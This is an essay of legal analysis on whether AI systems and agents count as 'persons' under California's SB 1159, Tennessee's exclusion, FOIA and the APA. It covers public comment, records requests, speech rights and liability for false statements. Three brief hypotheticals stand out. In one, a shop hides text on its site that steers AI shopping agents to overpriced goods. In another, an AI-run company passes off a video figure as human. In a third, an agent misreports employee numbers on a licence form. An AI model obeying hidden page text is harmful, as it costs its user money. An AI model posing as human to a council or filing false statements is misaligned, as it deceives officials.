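### A company run by an AI system

Suppose an AI system runs an LLC that owns delivery robots. A city council plans to tax the robots, and the LLC asks to speak at the meeting. The Brown Act gives "members of the public" a chance to address the council, and SB 1159 excludes AI systems, but not companies, from that phrase.

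The council could cite the legislature's statement that the protected terms refer to human beings and to entities "capable of genuine participation in democratic governance". It would say this company isn't capable of that, because no human being deliberates inside it. The LLC would answer that the state registered it, and that the quoted words appear only in the findings. The exclusion clause has no test of how a company reaches its decisions. In *Rowland*, Justice Souter treated a missing test as a sign that Congress had not meant to include organisations. Here the missing test helps the company, because without one a council could question the sincerity of any business it disliked.

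The result may depend on who speaks. If the LLC sends a human spokesman, the council should hear him, since he is a member of the public. If a synthetic voice joins by video, the council can reasonably refuse to hear it because the speaker is an AI system. The LLC could argue that the voice is its tool, but it could not rely on the savings clause, which covers only natural persons. The council would probably win, though a judge who focused on the company's right to speak might disagree.

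A records request is easier for the LLC, because the Public Records Act names limited liability companies and the clerk doesn't have to hear anyone speak. The city could cite the phrase "other nonhuman entities", but a court is unlikely to let that phrase override the Act's list.

If the LLC sent a lifelike video figure and let the council believe the figure was human, the LLC would risk breaking the new ban on faking a human being's participation. The LLC is a person, so it can break the ban, but a prosecutor or plaintiff would have to prove that it acted "knowingly", which is difficult if software alone made the decision.

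### Requests and comments to federal agencies

The Freedom of Information Act gives "any person" a right to request agency records, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to let "interested persons" comment on proposed rules. Neither mentions AI. Courts apply the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of "person" to both Acts, and it lists individuals and several kinds of organisation.

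An advocate for an AI agent would point out that this list is open and that "private organization" is broad. Congress has also written express exclusions when it wanted them, as in 2002, when it barred intelligence agencies from releasing records under the Act to foreign governments and their representatives. It has never written a similar exclusion for software.

These arguments are weak. The bar on foreign governments was necessary because they could otherwise have qualified, so a court can infer little from it about AI agents, which were never on the list. Everything on the list is a human being or an organisation of human beings, and the Ninth Circuit refused to count whales and dolphins as an "association" under the same definition. No federal court appears to have decided whether an AI agent is a "person", but a ruling that it is would be very surprising.

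The agent's user is clearly a person. If her name is on the request, an agency has no good reason to treat it as anyone else's. If no name appears, the agency can usually avoid deciding whose request it is, because the Act requires requesters to follow each agency's published procedures, which normally call for contact details.

Recent federal advice concentrates on workload. In early 2026, a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee surveyed 193 current and recent records staff. Only 7% were unconcerned about the volume of records their agencies process, and staff reported receiving more AI-generated requests. The committee's *Volume and Frequency Recommendations and Justifications* (2026) reports that some agencies had lost as much as 54% of their FOIA teams. The subcommittee recommended matching staff and technology to the workload and did not suggest redefining "person". According to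 the National Archives' *2024-2026 FOIA Advisory Committee Approves Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), the full committee approved its final report in July and addressed seven of its eleven recommendations to Congress.

Comments raise a different problem, because an agency must consider the "relevant matter presented" to it. If an AI agent with no user finds a real arithmetic error in a rule's estimated cost and the agency ignores its comment, the AI agent can't sue, but a company that has to obey the rule can. Federal courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so the agency might argue that an objection raised only by an AI agent doesn't count. That argument appears to be untested, but it should fail because the requirement exists to give the agency a chance to correct its mistakes, and the comment gave it that chance.

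### A clarification that may change nothing

The legislature declared in SB 1159 that it intended "to clarify" the meaning of "person". If AI systems were never persons, the exclusion clauses changed nothing. Courts dislike readings that make some of a statute's words useless, or "surplusage", so an agency might argue that the clauses must do something more, such as letting it refuse requests that people write with AI.

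The two houses' committees described the existing law differently. The Assembly committee noted that no agency treated AI systems as people. The Senate privacy committee thought agencies "could be legally required" to treat automated requests like any others, because most records laws did not distinguish between them. On the Senate committee's account, the exclusion clauses are useful because they free agencies from that duty, so a court need not invent another use for them.

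The savings clause gives agencies a better argument, and the one most likely to succeed against a heavy user. If a person who uses AI is always the real requester, the clause and its condition on volume seem unnecessary. An agency could say that the condition must have some effect, so anyone who exceeds an ordinary volume loses the right to an answer. But the US Supreme Court said in *Rimini Street v. Oracle* (2019) that redundancy is "not a silver bullet," and legislatures often add words for reassurance. The Assembly committee added these to protect people "to the extent" that the bill affected them at all.

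The word "clarify" also matters for requests pending when the new definitions take effect. Suppose a city receives a bot's request in December 2026 and refuses it in January 2027. If SB 1159 only explained the old law, the answer is the same under both definitions. If it changed the law, the requester could argue that the old definition governs. In *Western Security Bank v. Superior Court* (1997), the Supreme Court of California held that a legislature's claim to be clarifying the law deserves consideration but doesn't bind a court.

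Findings can likewise help a judge choose between two plausible readings, but they can't override the operative text. SB 1159's findings would be an awkward guide because the legislature first described these laws as enabling "natural persons" to take part, then a few paragraphs later included "legally recognized entities" as well. A city and a company could therefore each cite the findings in support of its own reading.

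Cabaldon's assurances at the hearings will probably count for less than the findings. California courts rarely treat one legislator's remarks as evidence of what the whole legislature meant, even if that legislator wrote the bill. Someone who sends thousands of AI-written requests because Cabaldon said it was allowed would be taking a risk.

### Speech, petition and the right of access

The First Amendment protects speech and the right to petition the government, but it doesn't oblige the government to respond. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to make officials listen to their views. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), it held that the Constitution doesn't guarantee access to all the information that freedom-of-information laws provide. A state can therefore exclude AI agents from its records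 law with little risk of violating the US Constitution.

Excluding people is riskier, especially at public meetings. A council that invites comments may limit their length and subject, but it may not choose among speakers by viewpoint. If a clerk discards suspected AI emails only when they oppose a project, the senders have a strong First Amendment claim. They could challenge the clerk's conduct without contesting the definition of "person."

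In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the First Amendment can protect an AI system's output because of the rights of the people who create and use the system, even if the system has no rights itself. On that view, a council restricts a human speaker when it refuses a resident's AI-written comment. Courts have not settled the point. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A comment that the resident has read and sent is an easier case for protection, because she has adopted the words as hers.

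California's constitution is likely to matter more in records disputes. Besides setting the rule on narrow reading, it requires findings in any new law that limits access. The findings must show what interest the limit protects and why it is needed. The legislature's account of overwhelmed offices probably meets this requirement for a limit on machines, but not for one on people.

### How much weight do agencies' own readings get?

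Federal courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered until the US Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

The change makes little difference to who counts as a "person" under federal records law. Courts had already refused to defer to agencies on the meaning of the Freedom of Information Act, because every agency applies it and no single agency is in charge of it. Agencies still have room to set procedures, including how to run a comment period. A rule that every electronic comment must include a working contact address would therefore be easier to defend than a declaration that "interested persons" excludes anyone who uses AI, which a court would review afresh as an interpretation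 of the statute.

California judges also decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the state's Supreme Court said that the weight of an agency's reading depends on things like its expertise and how carefully it considered the question. A city clerk's view of "ordinary participation" would carry very little weight, particularly if another city's clerk disagreed. A formal opinion from the state's attorney general would carry more weight.

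Agencies may get more leeway on questions of fact, depending on the state. In Illinois and Washington, the special rules apply if a public body *reasonably believes* it is dealing with a machine, so the body can be wrong and still have followed the law. California's SB 1159 has no such wording, so a city that mistakes a person for a bot can't defend itself just by showing that the mistake was reasonable.

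### "No person shall" under a code-wide exclusion

California's exclusion clauses mainly affect rights to take part in government. Tennessee's 2026 exclusion applies across its code, so it also affects prohibitions. Suppose the resident's small business has twelve employees and is in Tennessee. She tells her AI agent to renew a licence, and the agent reports three employees, which lowers the fee. Suppose also that the licensing statute begins "No person shall submit a false statement to the department".

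The agent can't break this rule because it isn't a person. The business probably can, since it chose the agent to complete the form, which went out in the business's name. If the penalty is a civil fine that doesn't depend on fault, the department should be able to collect it. The exclusion helps the department a little, because the business can't claim that another person made the statement. No court has yet applied Tennessee's definition to a case like this.

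If the statute forbids *knowingly* submitting a false statement, the department would struggle to prove a violation, because the owner and the company that supplied the agent were both unaware of the error. Neither Tennessee's definition nor California's AB 316 would satisfy the knowledge requirement. In a criminal case, a court would also read unclear wording in the defendant's favour, so the most likely answer is that nobody broke the rule.

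The owner would be in more trouble if she had told the agent to lie. Tennessee law holds people criminally responsible for causing an "innocent or irresponsible person" to do a forbidden act. An AI agent no longer fits that description, if it ever did. But prosecutors shouldn't need that provision, because they can argue that the owner submitted the false statement herself, using software as she might have used a printer.

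The exclusion may also matter when a machine is the target. Suppose a shop hides text on its website that tricks AI agents into choosing the most expensive cartridge, and a statute forbids deceiving "another person". The shop could argue that it deceived only software. A court would probably treat the buyer as the victim, because the buyer paid too much as a result of the trick. The shop's argument is stronger if the statute requires the victim to have read and believed a false statement, since no human saw the hidden text.

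To deal with the missing state of mind, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, suggest holding the people and companies behind an AI system to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Under a statute written that way, the department would ask whether the owner should have checked the form and whether the supplier should have made the agent more reliable. It would not have to prove that anyone knew about the three employees.

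*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the law could treat AI agents as having legal duties without making them persons. Tennessee's definition doesn't prevent this, since a legislature could write "no person or AI agent shall". Developers would then have a clearer standard to build into their systems. But an AI agent has no money to pay a fine, so the statute would still need to name a person to pay it.
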